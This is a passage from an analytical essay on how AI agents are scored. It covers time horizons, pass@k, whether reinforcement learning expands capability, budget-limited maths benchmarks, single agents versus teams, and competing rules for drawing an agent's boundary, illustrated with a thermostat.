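| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

Opus 4.5 led on the 50% time horizon but trailed on the 80% horizon. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a forum post that reproduces METR's statement, attributes the gap between the two horizons to Opus's success rate falling more slowly as tasks get longer, so that it does relatively well on long tasks and relatively badly on short ones.

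METR's curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, so we can use the four horizons to calculate where the two models' curves cross. On a five-minute task, Opus has an estimated 91% chance of success and Codex-Max 95%. The curves cross at about 46 minutes, where both models have a 74% chance. On an eight-hour task, Opus has a 43% chance and Codex-Max 28%. Opus is therefore the better choice for long tasks if someone can check the result and start again, and Codex-Max is better for short tasks that nobody will check.

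This reversal is less certain than it appears in the table. METR's range for the 50% horizon is 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus and 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes for Codex-Max, so the two overlap widely. Their 80% horizons differ by only five minutes. A commenter on the forum post points out that the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Opus solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours but about half of those that take four to sixteen, so a curve that falls steadily with task length cannot fit its results. METR has since enlarged the suite and corrected a mistake in its calculations, so these figures are also out of date. The harness is a less likely explanation for the reversal, because METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the companies' own coding harnesses did no better than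 METR's.

Many users need more than 80% reliability. A program that gets one invoice payment in five wrong does more harm than good. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects a similar trend at higher reliability, but a buyer can't tell from that which of two models would have the longer time horizon at that level.

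A model with a 50% success rate may have an even chance on every task, or it may always solve half of the tasks and never the rest. METR reports that GPT-5 fell between these extremes on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. More attempts would help only with that last third, assuming six runs are enough to identify the tasks it can't solve.

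### One attempt or nine

The usual score for repeated attempts is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has 100 problems. Model A solves 60 of them with probability 0.9 each and never solves the other 40. Model B solves each problem with probability 0.1.

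| Attempts per problem | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 60.0% | 57.0% |
| 9 | 60.0% | 61.3% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 99.5% |

Model A scores more than five times as high as model B with one attempt per problem, but B overtakes it with nine, even though neither model has changed. Increasing the number of attempts, k, favors B because it can solve a wider range of problems than A, though less reliably.

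However, a user benefits from B's range only if they can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. The examiner can do this with an answer key, but a user who had one wouldn't need the model. A user who picks one of B's answers at random still has only a 10% chance of being right, however many answers B has produced.

Cole and colleagues ran each model eight times on every engineering task to measure how much of this benefit is available without the answer key. Choosing the best attempt by the hidden final test raised the scores of the seven strongest models by 14 to 18 points. Choosing by the score on practice cases, which agents could see while they worked, recovered about half of that gain on average. Two weaker models also changed order. Kimi K3.1 averaged 13.6% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 12.4%, but with the best of eight attempts Kimi reached 20.6% and DeepSeek 23.4%. The averages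 are close enough that the reversal may be chance.

### Does training make a model more capable?

In 2025, a crossing like the one in the invented example became the subject of a real dispute. Developers improve the reasoning of language models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. The model before this training is called the base model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images.

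The trained versions scored higher than the base models with one attempt, sometimes by nearly 30 points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to use reasoning that the base model could already produce, but doesn't give it new reasoning abilities. The trained model also loses some of the base model's range. In the example, training turns B into something more like A. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, can extend the learning model's range.

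*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, trained with its own method, stayed well ahead of their base versions as the number of attempts rose. The gap narrowed only for a much smaller model. But this experiment stopped at 16 attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross at tens or hundreds of attempts. The two results are compatible, since the curves in the smaller experiment might also have crossed with more attempts.

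A more basic objection is that right answers can be lucky guesses, which are negligible at one attempt but important at large k. Every answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the tests that Yue and colleagues used, is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing blindly would have a 12% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 128 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Language models don't guess blindly, but a model that makes more varied mistakes will get more right answers by accident.

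To see whether correct answers came from correct reasoning, Yue and colleagues checked the models' reasoning by hand on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. In a set of school-level problems, the base and trained models each had 25 of these. At least one attempt contained correct reasoning for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were 5 out of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 out of 6 for the trained model.

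These checks show that most of the rare successes were real, but they don't establish the base model's lead, because 24 against 23 and 5 against 4 are nearly ties. A stricter test would recalculate the whole pass@k curve and count only attempts with correct reasoning, though this would take a lot of reading at 1,024 attempts per problem. The programming results are better evidence for Yue and colleagues' claim, since a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

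Even if the base model does overtake the reinforcement-trained one when both get enough attempts, it isn't necessarily more capable. Yue and colleagues count a problem as within a model's reach if the model solves it at least once in k attempts, and they admit that even random text would contain the solution if k were astronomically large. They consider 128 or 1,024 attempts realistic. That is true for a company with an automatic checker and a large computer, but a student asking for homework help gets about one attempt. Reinforcement learning can make a model both better and narrower, and the dispute is largely about which k the word "capacity" should refer to.

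### Two problems for $20,000, five for $220,000

Mathematical proofs avoid the problem of lucky guesses if a computer can check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of this kind, with 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, chose them for their difficulty and importance. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Because Lean can check a proof without an answer key, extra attempts are useful even to someone who doesn't know the answer.

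Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave every model the same budget of $300 per problem, and each attempt could last up to 72 hours. Four of the five models solved nothing. The fifth, Astra, solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and some changes to the harness, and Astra solved three more.

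| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems within the fixed budget and 5 across all attempts. In the table, every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so no number of $300 attempts would have produced those runs. Astra might have found cheaper solutions with enough tries, but it seems to have needed longer attempts. It solved the other two problems every time it tried them.

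The additional attempts solved more problems, but at a higher average cost. The official run cost Epoch AI about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, because most of the money went on problems that Astra never solved. Most of the other 63 problems had two to five attempts each. Reporting only the cost of the successful attempts would be misleading because it would leave out the money spent on failed ones.

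Astra's five is not comparable with the other models' zero because the others did not get the larger budget, so Epoch AI leaves the five out of its official score. The four models with zeros also can't be ranked against each other. A fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but if it is too small for most of the models, the test shows only which ones are above the threshold.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. A low score at $300 is therefore weak evidence that a problem is beyond current AI. But a solution with no record of the number of attempts or their cost is little evidence of how a model would do on the next problem, and it can't be compared with Astra's results at $300.

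An earlier Epoch AI study of a different set of mathematics problems, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, pooled 32 runs of GPT-5 with dozens of runs of other companies' models. It counted every problem that any run had solved and called the score "pass@the-kitchen-sink". The score is useful for estimating what the AI systems of the time could solve collectively, but no single model achieved it. Adding runs of another company's model enlarges the group being measured rather than giving GPT-5 more attempts.

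### When teams gain and when they lose

In pass@k, the copies of a model work separately. Developers also build teams of copies that divide up a task and send one another messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks, using models from three companies. In the first kind of team, the members work separately and a final step joins their answers together. In the second, a coordinator assigns and checks the work. In the third, the members debate. The fourth combines a coordinator with direct contact between members.

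The changes in this table are relative to the single agent, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as +81%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

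Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, the effect of using a team instead of a single agent was −0.3%, but this average hides differences between tasks. In financial analysis, one member could read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third could look into its operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the item in three moves, while the team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every member could already see.

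Kim and colleagues also conclude from these results that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The table supports this rule only loosely, because one kind of team still did slightly better than single agents on office work, where single agents did best. The full statistical model explains a little over a third of the variation in results. The data come from language models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each combination of model and team attempted only 20 software repair tasks, so a difference of 2% is less than one task.

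It's also unclear whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues write that they matched total computation by giving each team member fewer rounds of reasoning than the single agent. But they also report overheads of 58% to 515% for the teams, which they describe as 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget. If the teams did use more tokens, their losses in Minecraft are worse than they look, and part of their gain in financial analysis may come from the extra computation.

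### The case for one agent

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that such extra computation explains many of the reported advantages of teams. They begin with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. It implies that if one agent has all the information about a question, and a team member passes on a summary of it, the summary can't contain more about the right answer than the original did. A single agent with the original could write the same summary and continue as the team would have, so its best possible performance is at least as good as the team's.

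Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding a person's birthplace and then the river that runs through it. Each system got the same number of tokens for reasoning. Single agents did best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. Averaged over the models and question sets, single agents answered 29% correctly at that budget, and teams that debated answered 37%. With 500 tokens, single agents answered 39% correctly and the debating teams 38%. Tran and Kiela discount the smallest budget because it leaves no room for useful reasoning. That seems reasonable, but it means the claim that one agent is better also has to specify the token budget.

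Their theorem assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of all the information it is given, but real models tend to make more mistakes as their input gets longer. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) weigh these mistakes against the information lost when one agent hands over to another. Their example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. Its chance of a mistake rises from about 1% at the first transaction to 5% by the 22nd and 19% by the 100th, because the record it must read keeps growing. A fresh agent starts with a short summary instead, but each handover has a 2% chance of losing something important.

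With their illustrative numbers, we can work out the chance of getting through 20 transactions without a mistake:

| Arrangement | Handovers | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0 | 57% |
| Four agents with five transactions each | 3 | 71% |
| Twenty agents with one transaction each | 19 | 56% |

Four agents do better than one, but twenty do slightly worse than one because the handovers add more risk than the shorter records remove. If each handover carried a risk of about 10%, four agents would also do slightly worse than one. With only five transactions, splitting the work would have no benefit.

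Anchan and Sen then measured both costs in a real model on a task of this kind, and predicted from the measurements that teams whose members handled five steps each would start to win at about ten steps. The teams did win at 20, 50 and 100 steps. Anchan and Sen tested only one task with one fairly small model, and nothing shorter than 20 steps, so the threshold of about ten steps is still a prediction. But the experiment shows how Tran and Kiela can be right about short questions while other researchers find large gains from dividing up long jobs.

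Splitting a model's running time between separate attempts can also lower its score. Cole and colleagues gave two models either one full-length run on an engineering task or two runs of half the length, keeping whichever short run did better on the practice cases. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher on average. It would still have scored 3.4 points higher if the better short run had always been kept.

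### One agent with a larger budget, or several agents?

Copies that never communicate are the simplest case. If a program checks their answers and keeps a correct one, ten copies working at once are equivalent to one agent with ten attempts, except that they finish sooner. It makes sense to count them as one agent with a larger budget, as pass@k does.

Copies that exchange messages are harder to classify. Kim and colleagues define a single agent as one model working in one continuous loop, where every step has access to what came before. By this definition, a team consists of several agents because each member has its own record, which contains information that the others lack. If all the members could read every record at every step, the team would be hard to distinguish from one agent that alternates between roles.

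However, a single agent can also lose access to its earlier work. After compaction, for example, a model continues from a summary, much as a new team member would. Anchan and Sen point out that this divides the work without adding a second agent, and creates the same handover problems. A model with the same weights and the same summary could therefore count as either a colleague or the original agent with a poor memory. Whether we count one agent or two doesn't change the chance of success.

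*Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) compares language models in a group to the cells of an animal, which we can treat as parts of a larger individual. It also suggests that an individual could be spread across a model's weights, stored memory and tools. On that view, two copies with the same weights might be one individual if they read and write the same memory, and two if their memories are separate. This is a proposal for research rather than a finding, but it fits the evidence that access to information matters more than the number of copies.

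An examiner can often charge everything to one budget and score the result without deciding whether the copies count as one system. In the Erdős test, the harness lets a model delegate work to subordinate copies of itself, and the $300 budget covers them all. Epoch AI scores the result as the model's own, whether or not it used any copies. The score measures what $300 of that model can do in that harness, which is what a buyer would want to know. It doesn't show how well one copy would do alone.

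An equal-budget comparison shows whether dividing the work is a better use of the same resources on the tasks tested, not whether teams are more intelligent than individuals. The result may not hold at a different budget, and it depends on whether the budget is measured in tokens, time or some other unit. A comparison at equal tokens doesn't count the time a team saves by working in parallel. Suppose a single agent needs four hours to review a contract, and four copies can do it in an hour and a half but use twice as many tokens. The single agent does better if both must use the same number of tokens, but only the team can meet a two-hour deadline.

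## Rules for choosing the boundary

An examiner who counts everything a team of language models uses against one budget can score the team without deciding how many agents it contains, but most measurements require that decision. Researchers have proposed several rules for finding an agent's boundary from the way its parts behave. If one of these rules worked, two examiners who disagreed about whether to include Otto's notebook or a model's harness could settle the disagreement by calculation.

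A household thermostat is a convenient test for a boundary rule because it has few parts. A sensor reads the room's temperature, and a switch compares the reading with a dial that somebody has set. If the room is too cold, the switch turns on the boiler, which warms the room and raises the sensor's next reading. The weather also affects the room. Abel and colleagues used a thermostat to show that each condition of agency needs a prior choice, so a rule that could choose the boundary here would be real progress.

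### Markov blankets

One rule draws the boundary at a Markov blanket, which separates a system from its surroundings as the cards separate the two postal chess players. In a diagram of causes and effects, there is a standard recipe for finding one. Take the direct causes of whatever is inside, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. For one trip round the thermostat's loop, the recipe gives these blankets:

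| Inside | Markov blanket |
|---|---|
| Switch | Sensor reading, dial, boiler |
| Sensor and switch | Room temperature, dial, boiler |
| Sensor, switch and boiler | Room temperature now and a moment later, dial, weather |

The weather appears in the last row because it and the boiler both affect the room's later temperature. If the room warmed up on a freezing day, the boiler was probably on, so someone who knows the later temperature can learn about the boiler from the weather.

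The recipe works for any group of variables in the diagram, so it can't be used to identify which group is the agent. Supporters of the approach accept that there are many blankets. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues use blankets to mark the boundaries of living things, and *The Markov Blankets of Life* (Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2018) describes an organism as blankets within blankets, down to the parts of its cells. This may describe life well, but it doesn't help an examiner decide whether to score the cell or the animal.

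In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) make a deeper objection, arguing that researchers have confused two kinds of blanket. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is part of a statistical model and helps a scientist make calculations. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. Finding a Pearl blanket does not establish that there is a Friston blanket. For example, a cold front can belong to the thermostat's Pearl blanket without being part of its surface. Bruineberg and colleagues also distinguish a scientist who uses a model to draw inferences about an organism from an organism that itself draws inferences. They argue that only a research programme about the organism's own inferences could support claims about real boundaries, and that it would need philosophical premises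 that the success of the mathematics does not supply.

Maxwell Ramstead, who has worked with Friston, replied in *The Empire Strikes Back*, questioning both distinctions. He draws on instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are tools and not pictures of reality. This may protect the use of blankets in biology, but it gives an examiner little help, because a model's usefulness depends on its purpose. The thermostat's diagram shows real physical influences and still has several blankets, so it wouldn't be enough for defenders to say that they derive blankets from such influences rather than from a diagram drawn for convenience.

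López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, largely side with Bruineberg and colleagues and treat Markov blankets as modelling tools that come after a theory of agency. They point out that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all fit the same kind of statistical description. They think we need to explain which systems produce and maintain their own boundaries, as a cell does when it builds its membrane. A thermostat does not, since its casing is made in a factory.

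### Information about the future

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) use a different statistical pattern to find boundaries. They propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. This definition is meant to let visitors to another planet find its inhabitants without knowing in advance what a body or a membrane looks like there.

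The visitors would divide their measurements into a system and an environment and record both at regular intervals. Let S be the system's present state, S′ its next state, and E the environment's present state. The mutual information I(S′; S) is the number of bits that knowing S tells us about S′, and a vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Krakauer and colleagues define four measures:

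- **Organismal individuality**, A* = I(S′; S), is how much the system's present state tells us about its next one.
- **Colonial individuality**, A = I(S′; S | E), is how much the system's present state adds for someone who already knows the environment.
- **Environmental determination**, nC = I(S′; E | S), is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system.
- **Environmental coding**, NTIC = A* − A, is high when the system already carries information about its environment, and negative when the two predict the future mainly in combination.

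A simplified thermostat shows how these work. Suppose that the boiler is either on or off and the room either warm or cold. The boiler is on in any minute that follows a cold one, and the room is warm in any minute that follows one with the boiler on. The house then repeats a four-minute cycle: boiler on in a cold room, on in a warm room, off in a warm room, off in a cold room. For an observer who starts watching at a random point, the measures in bits are:

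| Interval between observations | System | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | Thermostat and boiler | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One minute | Thermostat, boiler and room | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Two minutes | Thermostat and boiler | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two minutes | Thermostat, boiler and room | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If we observe the house every minute, the boiler's current state gives no information about its next state, which depends entirely on the room. Adding the room makes the future fully predictable, so the room seems to belong to the individual. If we observe every two minutes, the boiler is always in the opposite state from last time. Its next state, like the room's, is then perfectly predictable from its own current state, so the two look like separate individuals. In an earlier version of the theory, also called *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014)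 warn that the choice of time scale is critical and suggest that the calculation itself will show which scales and variables deserve support, but in this house it supports both intervals equally well.

The environment's behaviour matters too. Krakauer and colleagues simulated a two-state system driven by its environment. The system had a high nC when the environment was random. When the environment had a memory, the same influence appeared as a high A*. A thermostat in a draughty hut might therefore count as driven from outside, while an identical one in a well-insulated house might count as more of an individual.

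A bigger problem is that A* and A never fall when the system grows. If the house next door has the same heating and cycles independently, the two houses together have an A* of 4 bits. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't find precise boundaries without a penalty for size, and say that finding the best division was not their aim. A fixed penalty per variable would not separate the two houses, because the second adds as much information per variable as the first.

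In the 2014 version, we enlarge the system until further additions no longer improve the prediction of its future. Adding a second animal's limbs, for example, is unlikely to help predict what the first animal will do. This rule works if we are predicting only the first animal's future. But the formula for A* also counts the future of whatever we add, so we must choose beforehand whose future matters, which is nearly the same as choosing the boundary ourselves.

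A later study, *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, applies a stricter version to ecosystems. It counts a group of species as an individual if the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if any addition makes the prediction worse. Under this version, neither the thermostat nor the two-house street would grow without limit. The "environment" in the study consists only of the other species, because the model leaves out non-living factors such as the weather. The rule can only draw boundaries among things that somebody has measured. Even then there are many candidates, since *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables can form a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is more than a million for twenty variables.

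### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Applying this rule requires experiments. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more careful with money, but a rock that blocks a pipe would not adjust if someone widened the pipe.

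The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse heads left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that heads right gets it 70% of the time. If the experimenter switches to putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, heading right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has had enough trials to notice will start heading left.

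The full procedure works as follows:

1. List the variables, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. For each one, also list the mechanism that determines it, such as how slippery the ice is.
2. Change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and record which other mechanisms respond. The mouse's way of choosing responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese.
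3. Make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse stops caring about the ice, so its position was only a means to an end.
4. Make the mouse's choice irrelevant to everything that follows. It stops adapting altogether, so it had been adapting for the sake of the results.
5. Label the choice as a decision and the cheese as a goal, and assign connected decisions and goals to one agent.

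Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions, goals and agents under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available action and that the experimenter can alter every mechanism in a way the agents can notice.

The thermostat experiment replaces the heater with a device that cools the room. An ordinary thermostat keeps turning the device on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished program usually does not.

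This answer is more definite than those the two statistical rules give. It is also useful in practice, because an engineer who wants to know why a system pursues a goal should often look at how people built or trained it. But the answer still depends on how long the experimenter waits. A thermostat that tries both settings and keeps the one that warms the room would pass the test without its designers, unless the test ended after its first attempt.

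Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends on the list of variables. If the list omits a goal, the procedure labels the goal's direct causes as goals. If it omits the family's comfort, for example, the room's temperature appears to be the system's goal. If the list omits a decision, that decision's direct effects appear to be decisions. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that matter to the investigation and that someone can clearly measure and change. This is sensible, but investigators could still choose different lists.

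The level of description can change the number of agents. One common type of learning program has an "actor", which picks actions, and a "critic", which estimates how good each action is. The procedure finds two agents with different goals in a detailed diagram of such a program, while a coarser diagram contains one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard both diagrams as accurate. The coarser diagram also shows that the program has a reason to influence its surroundings, which an analyst could miss by modelling only the critic as an agent.

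Conversely, the procedure merges a person and a robot that share a goal into a single agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error to fix in future work. The procedure might also merge ants carrying the same load, or copies of a language model working on the same task.

### Whether goals help to predict behaviour

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They compare two sets of explanations for a system's behaviour. "Device" explanations describe how it reacts to each input, and "agent" explanations describe a goal that it pursues more or less efficiently. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

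P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the weighted average of the probabilities that one set of explanations gave to the behaviour before anyone observed it.

One test of the method used a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to one in favour of an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because the route was hard to explain without the goal.

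In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If the agent explanations allow only one fixed goal, the calculated odds are about a trillion to one in favour of a device. If they allow a change of goal, the odds become about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. The triangle's path is the same in both calculations, so the verdict depends on which explanations the observer considers.

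Following Dennett, Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" between a mechanism and an agent with a goal, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". A falling stone is easier to predict with physics than by giving it a goal. The neural network that chose AlphaGo's moves in Go is much easier to describe as trying to win than as a huge list of numbers, even though it only reacts to the board.

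The method takes the system's boundary as given, so it tests whether something is an agent but doesn't determine where the agent ends. We could apply it to several boundaries and choose the one that scores highest. Including the person who sets the dial would probably help the agent explanation, since she turns the heating up for guests and down when she goes out. But she alone would be an even better example of an agent.

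*Discovering Agents* raises two objections to the method. A system with few possible behaviours, such as a switch that is either on or off, gives an observer little to compress. The method also considers only what a system does, so it could mistake the lucky rock in the pipe for an agent. Orseau and colleagues would presumably accept that their verdicts are relative to an observer, since their subtitle is *A Relative Definition of Agency*. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) explains that the intentional stance roughly implies that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. It also notes that Orseau and colleagues tried their test only on small grids.

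### Starting from the decision

An examiner can choose the boundary based on how the score will be used, without first finding the agent's true boundary. Two invented thermostats, Quick and Patient, illustrate this. Quick turns the boiler off when the room reaches the right temperature. Patient turns it off earlier because it has learned that the radiators stay hot for a while. Each thermostat's score is its average error in degrees.

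| | On a test bench | In a house with a slow boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Patient | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The bench test puts the boundary around the sensor and switch. It suits a manufacturer who wants to find faulty parts. The house test scores the thermostat together with the boiler, which suits a family that already owns such a boiler and is choosing a thermostat for it. The family should buy Patient, and it doesn't need to decide which device is better in itself.

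This rule is the most useful of the five, but applying it is the least like discovering something about the thermostat. Readers may have different decisions to make, and Quick's manufacturer can always advertise the one that favours Quick. If the examiner announces the boundary before running the tests, they at least can't choose it to suit the results. The rule also doesn't help a biologist who only wants to know whether a flatworm is cleverer than an amoeba.

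The five rules give quite different answers for the same device:

| Rule | Result for the thermostat | What someone must choose first |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | A blanket around any group of parts | Which group to ask about |
| Informational | One individual with the room, or two without | Variables, time interval, cost of size |
| Causal | An agent only together with its designers | Variables, time allowed for adapting |
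| Predictive | On the borderline between agent and device | The boundary, the possible explanations |
| Practical | Sensor and switch, or those plus the boiler | The decision |

Barack and Jaegle's smallest-subsystem test gives yet another boundary, around the sensor, switch and boiler, because they can heat a cold room only together. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since the causal rule identifies whatever adapts to a change and the informational rule identifies whatever persists, and these need not be the same thing. But an examiner who wants to use a rule to choose the boundary still has to choose which rule to use.

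Following these rules is still better than choosing a boundary without explanation. Once two examiners agree on the variables and the time allowed, either can check the result of the causal test. The test can also show that a proposed boundary is wrong for their purpose, for example if all the adapting happens outside it.

### Scores over a range of frames

An examiner who can't justify a single frame can report several, as ARC Prize now does with its two kinds of harness. This requires more testing, and many readers will remember only one of the numbers. Averaging the scores would again require the examiner to choose weights, which can change the ranking. Patient has the higher average if bench and house count equally, but Quick does if the bench counts for 90%.

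A stricter rule is to call one agent better than another only if it does better in every frame. By this rule, neither Quick nor Patient is better than the other. A third thermostat with errors of 0.1 on the bench and 0.6 in the house would beat both, however a reader weighted the frames. Such rankings are useful because they hold even when readers disagree about the boundary.

The examiner has to say which frames are excluded from "every frame", as with Leike and Hutter's environments. One contrived test, such as a house where the thermostat's wires are crossed, should not be enough to reject a sensible claim about thermostats.

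Stating the range of conditions in which a lead holds often makes a claim more informative as well as more accurate. "Astra led Fable 5.2 when each had up to an eighth of the full time" gives a buyer more information than "neither model is better overall". A wide range is also some evidence that the lead comes from the agents rather than the examiner's choices.

*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) uses the same idea to find boundaries. It builds on the work of Krakauer and colleagues but adds interventions, partly because two exact copies have the same contents, so no information-theoretic property of those contents can tell them apart. Individuals appear, split and merge as the method's adjustable setting changes, and the range of settings over which a split persists measures how separate two individuals are. For copies of a language model that exchange notes, a graded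 answer may be more realistic than a count of one or two.

### Profiles

A profile replaces the single score with several. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose one for agency, built on four conditions:

- **Autonomy:** the system regenerates the structures that keep it going.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts in ways that tend to keep it viable.
- **Agency:** it adjusts its dealings with the environment in anticipation of possible futures.
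- **Open-endedness:** it can change what it is able to sense and do, and what counts as success for it.

They also suggest a provisional set of measurable signs. One is "semantic closure", in which a system's symbols help build the machinery that reads them, much as genes encode the proteins that copy and read genes.

A thermostat would do badly on this profile. It recovers when the room gets cold, as a flame does after a gust of wind, but López-Díaz and Gershenson consider such recovery too weak a sign of agency. The thermostat also does not repair itself, and its user or designer decides what temperature counts as success. A living cell would do much better because the activity of its parts maintains those parts.

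The four conditions are only partly ordered, so a system need not acquire them in a single fixed order. As under the strict policy for comparing scores, if one system is ahead on anticipation and another on self-repair, the profile records both facts and neither system is ranked above the other.

A profile preserves information that a total would hide, but it still depends on how the assessment is framed. López-Díaz and Gershenson call their programme "scale-explicit" because each assessment has to state its scale. Someone also has to choose the conditions, and theirs favour living things because they start from biology. Among language models, one agent in *AutoDataBench* had a different strongest area when the time limit changed, so even the shape of a profile can depend on the time allowed. A buyer who can afford only one system will also have to decide which entries in the profile matter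 most.

### One intelligence or many

The choice between a score and a profile reflects an older disagreement. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe two positions, with many researchers somewhere between them. Realists hold that intelligence is a single universal capacity that science can discover, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists hold that there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular body, history and environment, and that ranking such different systems is impossible or meaningless. When larger AI models steadily improve, a realist may see progress towards general intelligence, while a pluralist may see gains on particular tests.

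Desert ants illustrate the dispute. An ant finds its way home across bare ground by keeping track of how far and in which directions it has walked. This works very well in a desert but would work poorly in a forest full of obstacles and landmarks. Pluralists conclude that there is no single best way to navigate. Realists reply that ants and people use different methods to solve the same abstract problem of planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that researchers impose the description "path planning", and that the ant and the person have different problems because they are different agents in different places.

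Frame-dependence gives pluralists some support, because an examiner has to decide what counts as the problem, and the score can change with that decision. It also undermines the simple realist view that any well-made test will reveal one true ranking. The Legg-Hutter formula, which Oldenburg and colleagues treat as an example of realism, produces a single number only after someone chooses a reference machine.

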